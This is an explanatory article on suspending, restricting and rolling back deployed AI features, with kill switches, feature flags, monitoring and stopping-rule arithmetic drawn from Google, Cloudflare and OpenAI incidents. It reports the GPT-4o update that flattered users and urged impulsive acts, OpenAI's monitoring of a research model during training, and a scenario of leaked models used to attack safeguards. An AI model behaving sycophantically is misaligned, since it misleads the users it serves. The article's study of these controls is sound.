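# Suspending and rolling back deployed AI features, and handing decisions back to people

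## What suspending, rolling back and falling back to people mean

Suspending an AI feature means switching it off after people have begun to use it, for everyone or for some users or uses, with the option of bringing it back. Organisations do this when a feature turns out to cause harm, such as when a chatbot gives customers false information or a scoring system turns down people it should accept. They can also keep the feature running within tighter limits or return to an earlier version. Often somebody has to take over the work the feature was doing. A system that decides thousands of cases a day leaves thousands undecided when it stops, so stopping it also does harm. Much of the practical difficulty is weighing that harm against the harm of carrying on.

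### The Glendale graduation

In May 2026, Glendale Community College in Arizona used an AI system to read its graduates' names as they crossed the stage. The television station KYMA reported that the names did not appear to match the people walking. Then the names on the screen stopped changing, and the college halted the ceremony nearly an hour after it began. The fault spoiled the moment for about one hundred graduates, according to Phoenix New Times' *Glendale Community College used AI at graduation and it went horribly*, though other outlets reported hundreds.

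Six minutes into the pause, the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, told the audience that a new AI system was reading the names. She ruled out a second walk across the stage because the graduates had already handed over their cards. A few minutes later she changed her mind and let graduates who wanted to hear their names walk again. This time they gave their names to a person, who read them over the loudspeaker. One graduate told The Arizona Republic that roughly half the students had left before this offer, according to *College Graduation Ceremony Erupts In Boos After 'New AI System' Allegedly Misses* (2026). The article is from Comic Sands, an entertainment site and a weak source for anything more exact.

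The district that oversees the college apologised to the graduates, declined to name the vendor, and told Phoenix New Times that the college was still reviewing what had happened. The announcer was reading names correctly before the college had any public explanation of why the machine had failed. The announcer did not need an explanation or special training, because anyone who reads well can take over a list of names, but few AI features are that easy to replace.

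### The basic terms

Restriction leaves a feature running but narrows what it may do, how often, or for what purpose. For example, a chatbot is restricted if it still answers questions about opening hours but no longer answers questions about medicines. Suspension switches the feature off. The two can overlap, because an operator who switches a feature off for one group of customers has suspended it for them and restricted it overall.

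Rollback replaces the running version of an AI system with an earlier one, so a machine still makes the decisions. Glendale had no earlier version to return to because the reader was new, and a person with a microphone had usually done the reading.

Human fallback means that people make the decisions an AI system made before it stopped. In human review, which can happen while the system is running, a person examines a case with the authority and information to overrule the system. An organisation may have good reviewers for the few cases that customers dispute but no fallback for the rest. Having a fallback also does not guarantee that people will decide well when they suddenly have to take over.

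Restriction, suspension and rollback are all forms of containment, meaning action that limits further harm from a fault before anyone knows its cause or has repaired it. Repair means finding the cause and changing whatever was responsible, which may be the model, the data it receives, the software around it or the instructions that staff follow. Rollback is the easiest of the three to mistake for a repair, because good answers return at once. But the fault is still in the newer version and will come back if someone reinstalls that version unchanged. Containment also does nothing for people the system has already harmed. Helping them at Glendale took a further step, the second walk, which was the step the college hesitated over.

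The choice between these measures greatly affects the people who must do the work. A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. Its AI system decides 9,000, and 25 reviewers decide the other 1,000, at 40 each. One day the insurer notices that the system is making bad decisions.

| What the insurer does | Claims the AI system decides in a day | Claims left for people | Claims per reviewer |
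|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system running | 9,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Rolls back to an earlier version | 9,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Restricts the system, taking away one in ten of its claims | 8,100 | 1,900 | 76 |
| Suspends the system | 0 | 10,000 | 400 |

To handle claims at the normal pace without the system, the insurer would need 250 reviewers, ten times as many as it has. Even the mild restriction nearly doubles each reviewer's load. A rollback adds no work for the reviewers, but it helps only if the earlier version is free of the fault. After a full suspension, most claims would not be reviewed on the day they arrived, so the insurer would need a safe default, meaning a rule for claims that nobody can decide in time. It might, for example, pay small claims without review or let all the claims wait.

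### Who can stop what

The developer or the deployer of an AI system may be in a position to act. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) takes its definitions of these roles from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. The developer produces the system or parts of it, and the deployer is responsible for it once it is in real-world use. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the European Union's AI Act, which uses "provider" for roughly the developer's role and does not count a person who uses a system privately as a deployer. At Glendale, the college was the deployer and the unnamed vendor was presumably the developer. Large technology companies are often both.

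A deployer controls its own service. It can take a chatbot off its website or send claims to staff without anyone's permission. It cannot stop other organisations from using the same model, and it usually cannot change the model itself. It may also have less control over rollback than it expected. An insurer that rents its model over the internet can return to last month's version only if the developer still offers it.

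A developer that runs the model on its own computers and gives customers access through an interface can suspend or roll back the model for all of them at once. This also affects deployers whose use of the model was doing no harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications, which in some industries could cause loss of life or serious economic damage. They want developers to reserve the right to intervene in their contracts with customers, so that customers know in advance that it can happen. A developer can also target its interventions more narrowly, but while it can identify its paying customers fairly easily, it has more trouble identifying the people who use those customers' products.

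All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can run it on their own machines. Once a developer has published the weights, it can release a better version and urge everyone to switch, but it can neither make them switch nor delete their copies, so it can no longer stop the model everywhere. O'Brien and colleagues leave openly released models out of their proposals because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" there. A deployer that runs its own copy keeps its local controls and is better placed than most to roll back, since nobody can withdraw the old version from it.

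A leak has the same effect as a release, and it may also make other models less safe. In a hypothetical scenario in *Deployment corrections*, outsiders use a leaked model to devise attacks on the safeguards of another company's model. That company cannot fix the vulnerabilities fast enough, so it withdraws its model from all users.

### Where the framework for frontier models came from

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote *Deployment corrections* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2023. It deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They took catastrophe to mean something on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. Public work on such risks had concentrated on testing before release. They argued that tests would miss some dangers because the methods were immature,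 some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or inventive criminals use it, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts already had emergency stops, and O'Brien and colleagues did not claim the idea was new. AI companies had also withdrawn models before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, which made up false statements, after three days, when little depended on either of them. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it, and they wanted the preparations in place before then.

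Their list of corrections has five kinds:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some or admitting only approved ones
- limits on how often people can use the model
- limits on its capabilities or features, such as a filter on its output
- bans on certain uses
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

O'Brien and colleagues discuss rollback mainly as a fallback to offer customers whose service would otherwise break, alongside non-AI software and human operators, and don't give it its own heading. They caution that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on such fallbacks.

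The procedure for these measures comes from cybersecurity, particularly the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to handling computer security incidents. It has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action, settles who may decide to act and agrees fallbacks with its customers. During monitoring, it watches how the model behaves and how people use it, and passes worrying cases to someone with authority. Execution covers the decision to intervene, which does not have to wait for a diagnosis, and everything that follows directly from it, including notifying customers and regulators and switching to fallbacks. In recovery, the developer repairs the model, restores service and uses what it has learned to improve its preparations.

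In another of their scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists then find that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company follows its existing plan for this type of event and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts that limit only after several months, when it has identified the culprits and added further controls.

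These are thought experiments, and the case for the framework rests on analogy with other industries, not on any trial of it. The framework is also meant for developers, who have far more controls than a college or an insurer, but the order of its stages applies to deployers too. Glendale's president had to decide in front of a booing audience whether graduates could walk twice, the kind of question deployers should settle during preparation.

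### How often organisations respond this way

The broadest count so far of responses to AI incidents comes from news coverage. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 articles about AI incidents from three public databases and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify the responses. Of these articles, 6,893 (71 percent) stated a response. The model then sorted the responses into 32 categories, assigning up to five labels per article and 23,994 in all.

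Most of the headings came from an earlier classification, which researchers at MIT had built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. It covered monitoring, staged deployment and incident response, but had no separate heading for removing a feature. Popchanovska and colleagues found enough such cases in the news to add two headings. "System and feature restrictions" covers disabling or removing a capability and withdrawing a service, and "usage and access limitations" covers pausing or limiting use in a particular region, sector or situation. They also describe an incident with Air Canada's chatbot, after which the airline owed a refund of just US$482 and, by their account, suspended the chatbot altogether.

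The nine new headings received 9,629 labels, or 40 percent. These labels also cover lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and flat denials of responsibility, so restrictions and limitations together make up less than 40 percent. Those two headings do not match suspension exactly, because one includes promises never to use AI for a certain task and the other includes pauses in the rollout of a new product. No heading covers handing decisions back to people, so the count cannot be used to determine how often a human fallback followed a stop.

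The labels are moderately reliable. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 texts by hand, and rewording their instructions to the model changed the categories' shares by only 1 to 3 percent. This stability is reassuring, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

Press coverage is the larger problem. Reporters rarely have a company's own account to work from. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies with US securities filings and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent. An article may also appear before the operator has decided what to do, so a response may have followed even if the article doesn't mention one. Counting articles can also give famous cases too much weight. The AI Incident Database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, with one to 58 reports on each.

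Only 48 of those 962 incidents, 5 percent, carried a tag for a formal public response, though the editors had begun tagging only in 2023. This figure is lower than 71 percent mostly because the tag requires the developer or deployer to acknowledge the incident publicly, whereas GPT-5-mini was looking for any action by anyone, including courts and police. Press reports probably distort the frequency of suspensions in both directions, because dramatic withdrawals make news, while reporters are unlikely to hear of a feature that its operator switched off quietly before any customer complained.

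## Preparing to stop before a feature is launched

An operator that finds a fault in a live AI feature has little time to build a way to stop it, so it has to build one before launch. The insurer needs a way to switch off parts of its claims system separately, an earlier version that still runs, and a way to release changes gradually. It also needs a switch that works even when the claims system fails, and a person on call who is authorized to use it. It also has to be able to notice that something is wrong, which can take far longer than stopping the feature.

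Much of the best evidence on how stop controls fail comes from ordinary software, because cloud companies publish incident reports that give causes and times to the minute. Operators of AI features rely on the same kinds of control as those involved in Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 and Cloudflare's of December 2025, although neither outage started with a faulty AI model.

### Feature flags and staged rollout

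A feature flag is a setting that turns a software function on or off without anyone installing new software. The program checks the flag each time it reaches the function, and if the flag is off, it does whatever its programmers specified instead. The insurer could have one flag for the system's power to refuse claims and another for its power to pay them. It could set each flag separately for motor and home insurance, for new and existing customers, and for each region. If the system then began to refuse valid storm claims in the north, the insurer could send northern home claims to its reviewers and leave everything else unchanged. With a single flag for the whole system, it would have to either let the fault continue or give 25 people 10,000 claims. The insurer also needs to specify where cases go when each flag is off, such as a reviewer's queue, or those cases will go missing.

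Feature flags make staged rollout easy. The operator turns a change on for a small share of users, watches what happens, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

Google skipped this step before its outage of 12 June 2025. Service Control, a program in Google's cloud computing service, checks incoming requests against customers' permissions and quotas. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, engineers installed the new code region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change and none occurred during the rollout. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, the code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed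 in every region. Web orders and payments failed for customers of Ventrata, which uses Google Cloud.

Google blamed poor error handling and the lack of a feature flag. With a flag, it could have turned the check on for its internal projects first and then for customers, one region at a time, and it believes it would have caught the fault in staging, before it reached customers. That is plausible, but the flag would have helped only if a policy that triggered the fault had arrived while the check was on for few projects. Google had installed the code in stages, but the fault depended on data that reached every region at once. The insurer would repeat the mistake if it tried out each new model on a few claims but changed the model's written instructions for all claims together. Google has since promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, and to distribute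 copied data in increments.

The new check had a "red button", Google's name for a kill switch, but no feature flag. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, calls this combination surprising because, in the blogger's experience, engineers build such buttons on top of feature flags. Even without a flag that could keep a fault from reaching everyone, a kill switch can shorten the fault once it has.

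Feature flags can also cause failures. On 19 May 2025, a settings change in Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, turned off a feature flag by mistake. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Flags also make a system harder to test, because ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations and nobody will have tested most of them. The insurer should therefore have few enough flags to test the combinations it expects to use, and should keep a log of who changed each flag and when.

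Staged rollout also requires keeping the systems that receive a change first separate from those that serve everyone else. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI installed a faulty code change on machines that mainly managed low-priority work but turned out to manage some of its public services too. According to OpenAI (2025), one of its models worked poorly for outside developers for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function produced many more errors for about 35 minutes. Engineers rolled the change back and then barred those machines from managing public services.

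### Keeping an earlier version that works

Rolling back to an earlier model requires a saved copy of it, the instructions and software it ran with, and data in the format it expects. If an insurer adds a field to its claim form after launch, the old version may no longer be able to read the form. The insurer can guard against this by running the old version on copies of a sample of each day's claims, which also shows where the old and new versions disagree.

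Organisations may want to save money by dismantling whatever an AI system replaced. Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a financial firm that replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other way to do the work without AI, Shelby classes the model as "irreducible", meaning that the service fails if the model does. He suggests maintaining a set of rules to fall back on. Most of the expense is in the maintenance, because payment patterns change and someone has to update the rules even while they are not in use.

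A deployer that rents its model also risks the provider changing it without notice. Shelby recommends placing a layer of software between the service and the model so that the deployer can switch to another provider's model. The insurer could then switch if its provider withdrew the old version, though a model it has never tested on claims is a poor substitute for one that worked last month.

### Kill switches

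A kill switch stops a function at once, usually for everyone. It should sit outside the system it stops, because a system that has gone wrong may no longer respond to commands. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a switch, which the company introduced in November 2026 for its research. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which it sends with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before responding and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. The job's own program can keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, but it receives no more output from any model.

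OpenAI put the switch there because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, so a stop command inside that code would be unreliable. Far fewer programs run the models, and every job has to go through one of those programs. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public products, which run on more centralised systems that already have their own way to take a model down, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A deployer can still copy the design. The insurer could put its switch where claims enter the AI system, so that a stop would work even if the system had frozen.

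A well-placed kill switch can still do damage when somebody uses it on something new. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually installing protection against a newly disclosed security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. The tool had no effect on customers and nobody needed it at the time, so they followed the standard procedure and turned it off with a kill switch that had worked well in earlier incidents. The switch worked through a settings system that reached every server within seconds.

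The tool consisted of test rules that another rule ran through an action named "execute". Cloudflare (2025) reported that nobody had ever applied the kill switch to a rule with that action. The switch correctly kept the test rules from running, but a later step in the program still tried to read their results and failed because there were none. This mistake had been in the code for many years. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare returned errors for almost all requests to customers that used both its older software and a common set of its security rules. Those customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

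Just over two weeks earlier, another change had spread through the whole network and caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes, according to a later post from Cloudflare (2025). The company had then told customers it would prevent single updates from causing such widespread damage, but it had not finished the work by 5 December.

It is hard to make a kill switch both fast and safe. A gradual switch would have limited the damage in Cloudflare's December 5 outage, but an operator using a kill switch usually wants it to take effect everywhere at once. Cloudflare plans to add health checks and quick rollback to its rapid settings changes, which should catch some mistakes without much delay. An easier precaution is to test the switch beforehand on every kind of function it may have to stop. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches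 despite the outage, arguing that every system eventually behaves in ways its builders did not expect, and that operators then need as many ways as possible to change it while it runs.

The operator must also decide what should happen if the switch itself breaks. Control Room fails closed, so no research job gets any output if the software running the models cannot reach it. After its June outage, Google decided that Service Control should instead fail open, letting requests through when a check stops working. Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose between the two. The right choice depends on which error would do more harm. If the insurer's switch fails closed, a fault in the switch could suspend the whole AI system while it was working well. If it fails open, the insurer may be unable to stop a bad system. One reasonable compromise would be to let the AI keep paying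 small claims when the switch breaks, but stop it from refusing large ones.

The same separation matters for the tools that alert operators to a failure. Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that failed in June, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it in the same outage.

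### People with authority, and rehearsals

Somebody has to be available to use the switch. If the insurer's system decides claims at night, a named person and a deputy must be on call at night, with authority to stop the system without asking a director first. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an AI system take on more decisions only when its operator has tied each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. This is a design argument, not a tested scheme, but it is easy to apply. The insurer's signal might be the share of refusals for one type of claim that a second reader would reverse, the action might be to switch off refusals for that type, and the person might be the claims manager on duty.

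A rehearsal tests the controls and the people together. On an ordinary working day, staff switch the feature off for a small group of users, time each step, check that the cases arrive where they should, and switch it on again. If the insurer withdraws one in a hundred of the AI system's claims for a day, its reviewers get 90 extra claims, or about four each. This would probably reveal a flag that does nothing or a queue that nobody watches, but it would not show whether the 25 reviewers could cope with a full suspension. Shelby argues that a fallback that an organisation has written down but not resourced is not a control.

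### Time to detect, time to decide and time to stop

A fault does harm until someone has noticed it, decided to act and completed the stop. Any of these steps can be the slow one, although companies often advertise the speed of the stop.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Up to 2 minutes | About 8 minutes | About 30 minutes |
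| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | 12 or 15 minutes | About 2½ hours, including the stop | No separate figure |

Cloudflare released the change at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12. In the 21 minutes between the declaration and the reversal, staff had to find the cause and prepare the reversal as well as decide on it.

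Google's engineers knew the cause within 10 minutes, but their red button was not ready until about 25 minutes after the incident began and did not reach every region until about 40 minutes. Even then, one of the largest regions had not recovered, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Products that depended on Google Cloud recovered at different times. According to a Google status page (Google, 2025), the incident lasted about five hours for Gmail, Calendar and its other office products, from 17:58 to 23:00 UTC.

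Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a team that is unsure or cannot agree knows to stop. The monitoring that produces the alerts adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers.

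A month later a monitor flagged a research model's behaviour during a training run. The alert came after about 12 minutes according to CIOL, or 15 according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A person began handling the alert three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, they were unsure whether it should have, so it continued for about two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this run, staff exceeded its time limit by about two hours.

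Control Room speeds up the last step by halting a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) also includes this safeguard. The delay occurs because the software that runs the models reuses a recent permission for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but that would save little time if staff again spent hours deciding. A more useful feature is that the monitoring system can, in serious cases, send Control Room a stop order without waiting for a person. This will sometimes stop a job over a false alarm, and OpenAI has not published how often.

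A very fast stop would help the insurer even less. Suppose 1 percent of the AI system's 9,000 daily decisions are normally wrong, and a new version raises this to 2 percent. That makes 90 extra wrong decisions a day, or fewer than four an hour if claims arrive around the clock. Stopping in 25 minutes instead of 35 seconds would add one or two wrong decisions, while noticing the fault a week later would add 630.

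### Silent degradation

Cloudflare and Google noticed their faults within three minutes because their servers returned errors or crashed. But an AI system can keep answering on time and in the usual format while its answers get worse, which Shelby calls silent degradation. In his example, a lender expands into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application promptly, so every measure of availability looks healthy, but the model suits the new customers less and less. The same can happen when a provider changes a service's underlying model. Shelby wants firms to monitor a model's inputs and the accuracy of its results, and to set in advance the level of error at which they will treat the service as having failed.

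The quickest warning sign is a shift in the inputs. The insurer can compare today's claims with those it used to test the system, by size, type, region and wording, and get a result the same day because it doesn't need to know whether the decisions were right. That also makes the result weak evidence of whether the system is working. A hailstorm changes the mix of claims without causing any fault, and a bad new version can double the errors while the claims stay the same. So it helps to also watch outputs, such as the share of claims refused and the average payment.

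Shelby also recommends running the system regularly on a set of cases with known answers. The insurer could do this every night with claims it has already settled. This would reveal a sudden change in the model by morning, but not a new kind of claim, because the test set contains only past claims.

Sampled human checks measure errors directly. A reviewer takes a random sample of the claims the system has decided and decides each again, preferably without seeing the system's answer, which might sway the reviewer. The 1,000 claims that reviewers already handle each day cannot serve as the sample, because the AI system did not decide them. Each check may take only minutes, but the insurer needs hundreds to tell a real change in the error rate from chance.

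Complaints are easier to collect but arrive later. The customer has to receive the decision, realise that it is wrong and write in, which could easily take weeks. Customers who receive too much money will seldom write, so complaints can reveal wrongful refusals but very few overpayments. Praise is no more reliable, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

Appeals are slower still, but they produce firmer evidence because a person re-examines the case. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, reflects decisions the system may have made months earlier. It can also fall while the number of proven mistakes rises. If reviewers reverse 20 of 100 appeals in one month and 40 of 400 in the next, the rate halves but the number of reversals doubles. The insurer should track both the rate and the number of reversals, sorted by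 the date of the original decision, to see when the trouble began.

### How long a small trial takes to reveal a fault

Suppose the insurer tries its new version on 1 percent of the AI system's claims, or 90 a day. At the normal error rate of 1 percent, it should expect about nine wrong decisions in ten days. That number will vary by chance, and the usual measure of the variation is the standard deviation. For n decisions with an error rate p, it is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), or about three here. If the insurer raises the alarm only at three standard deviations above normal, it will wait for 18 errors. Chance alone would produce at least that many in about one ten-day period in 200.

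A version with an error rate of 2 percent produces 18 errors in ten days on average, so the trial needs about ten days to show the fault. Even then, the insurer has only about an even chance of reaching the alarm by the tenth day. In a full release, the system makes 9,000 decisions on the first day. The insurer would expect 90 errors, with a standard deviation of about nine, but would see about 180, too many to attribute to chance.

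These figures make the full release look better than it is, because they are based on the insurer seeing every error at once. Checking all 9,000 decisions in a day at the normal pace would take 225 extra reviewers. Suppose instead that the insurer can spare one reviewer, who checks 40 decisions a day, or that it relies on complaints, which take 30 days to arrive. Suppose also, generously, that every error leads to a complaint.

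| How errors come to light | Trial on 1 percent: days to show the fault | Trial: extra wrong decisions | Full release: days to show the fault | Full release: extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| One reviewer checks 40 a day | 22 | 20 | 22 | About 2,000 |
| Complaints after 30 days | 40 | 36 | 31 | About 2,800 |

With one reviewer, the operator finds the fault no sooner in the full release than in the trial, but the full release causes a hundred times as many extra wrong decisions. How soon the fault is found depends on how many decisions the reviewer checks, and releasing the version to more customers does not increase that number. Operators that take longer to notice errors therefore have a stronger reason to start with a small group.

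The insurer can also make better use of its reviewer before the trial begins. It can run the new version on copies of all 9,000 claims while the old version still makes the decisions, and give the reviewer only the claims on which the two disagree. The new version's mistakes harm no customers during this test, and the reviewer spends no time on claims that both versions decide the same way. This method misses mistakes that both versions make, but the new version did not introduce those.

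A small trial can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000, perhaps because it needs an unusual combination of policy and injury. The system must decide about 30,000 claims to have a 95 percent chance of the fault appearing at least once. That would take 333 days in the trial and between three and four days after full release. Few operators would run a trial for most of a year, so the insurer will probably encounter such a fault only after full release. It should therefore keep its flags, its earlier version and its on-call rota in place after the trial ends.

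## Deciding whether to stop

An operator usually has to decide whether to stop a feature before it is sure the feature is faulty. It may have only a few complaints, an odd measurement or an uneasy colleague. Waiting for better evidence adds to the harm if the fault is real, while stopping on a false alarm interrupts a service that was working well. Companies rarely explain how they made this choice, but OpenAI did after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

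### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them when it shouldn't. The updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

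Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the expert testers who try out each new model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these impressions and released the new version.

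OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty version for four or five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

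OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when it cannot measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It did not say how strong the signs of a problem must be to block a release, or how strong the complaints would have had to be on Friday or Saturday to justify a rollback then. Both thresholds depend on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and how much from ignoring a real problem.

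### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the suspected fault is real, H the harm it does in a day if it is real, and C the cost of a day without the feature. Leaving the feature on costs p × H a day on average. Switching it off costs C a day whether or not the fault is real. The operator should therefore stop when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

H includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. C includes everything that gets worse while the feature is off, such as delays, overtime and any extra mistakes by the people who take over.

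Suppose the insurer suspects that a new version of its claims system, which decides 9,000 claims a day, has doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 percent. That would mean 90 extra wrong decisions a day. If each does about $5,600 of harm, mostly to customers, the fault costs about $500,000 a day. A day without the system costs $100,000, or about $11 per claim. The threshold for stopping is therefore a probability of 100,000 / 500,000, or 20 percent, that the fault is real. If the insurer always stopped at just over 20 percent, it would be right to do so even though nearly four in five of its stops would turn out to be unnecessary.

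The threshold is only as accurate as the two estimates it is based on. If a wrong decision did only $1,100 of harm, the fault would cost about as much per day as the stop, and even certainty that the fault was real would barely justify a full suspension. An insurer that has never estimated what a wrongful refusal costs a customer cannot work out its threshold, so it should make a rough estimate before launch.

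Stopping may also have a one-off cost, because staff have to move work between queues, write to customers and test the system before they switch it on again. If this costs the insurer $250,000 and the stop lasts ten days, it adds $25,000 a day and raises the threshold to 125,000 / 500,000, or 25 percent. If the stop lasts two days, the same cost raises the threshold to 45 percent.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold. The insurer can pay for a wrongly refused car repair later, with interest, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient who went months without urgent treatment. If some refused claims are for urgent treatment, and the insurer values the lasting damage at another $500,000 a day, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Pricing such damage is contentious, so an operator may prefer a flat rule, such as stopping on any credible sign of danger to life. Such a rule amounts to setting a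 very low threshold and is likely to cause many false alarms.

A growing backlog raises the threshold for stopping, because the hundredth day without a payment hurts a customer more than the first. Suppose the cost of being off starts at $100,000 a day and grows by $20,000 each day as undecided claims pile up. Over ten days it averages $190,000 a day, for a threshold of 38 percent. By day 21 it reaches $500,000, the same as the daily cost of the fault, so a full stop no longer saves money even if the fault is certain. A full suspension is therefore most useful in its first days, while the insurer prepares something less drastic.

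| Situation | Daily harm if the fault is real | Average daily cost of being off | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| One-off cost of $250,000, spread over ten days | $500,000 | $125,000 | 25% |
| Lasting harm worth another $500,000 a day | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| Backlog that adds $20,000 a day, over ten days | $500,000 | $190,000 | 38% |

### How much evidence is enough

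To use the rule, an operator has to turn a warning into a probability, which requires knowing how often such warnings are right. Suppose ten of every 100 updates to the insurer's system have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about six of those ten and 18 of the 90 sound updates. When they are uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is 6 in 24, or 25 percent. That is above the basic threshold, even though the testers' unease is wrong three times out of four.

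Good test results should lower this figure only if a faulty update would probably have failed the test. If the insurer's test catches five of the six faulty updates that worried the testers and passes all 18 sound ones, a pass reduces the chance of a fault to 1 in 19, about 5 percent. If faulty updates pass as easily as sound ones, the chance stays at 25 percent however good the results look. The favourable results of OpenAI's A/B test were probably almost useless as evidence about the problem that the testers had vaguely noticed. Most people enjoy some flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to score at least as well with users as an honest one.

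Delaying the update or rolling it back early would also have done little harm, because the previous version of ChatGPT still worked. Users would have gone without any improvements in the update for a few days, engineers would have spent some time on the change, and there would have been some risk of disruption. A modest suspicion would therefore have been enough to hold the update back while somebody wrote a test for sycophancy. After the release, a run of complaints on Friday or Saturday about the same behaviour would have justified changing the system prompt at once, since staff could make that change within hours and undo it as easily. OpenAI has not published when the complaints began or how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they object to nearly every update, their unease in April was weaker evidence of a problem than it seems in hindsight.

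Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right choice, mainly when switching is expensive. Suppose the insurer can find out by tomorrow whether the fault is real, using a special check of recent claims. If it stops today, it pays the $250,000 one-off cost and $100,000 for the day. If it waits and the alarm is false, it pays nothing. If it waits and the fault is real, it suffers $500,000 of harm and then has to pay the $250,000 anyway. Stopping today is cheaper only if p × 750,000 is more than 350,000, so the probability of a real fault must be above 47 percent. Without the one-off cost, the threshold for stopping today would still be 20 percent. Feature flags and a tested rollback speed up a stop, and by lowering the one-off cost they also make it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence.

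### Errors that come in clusters

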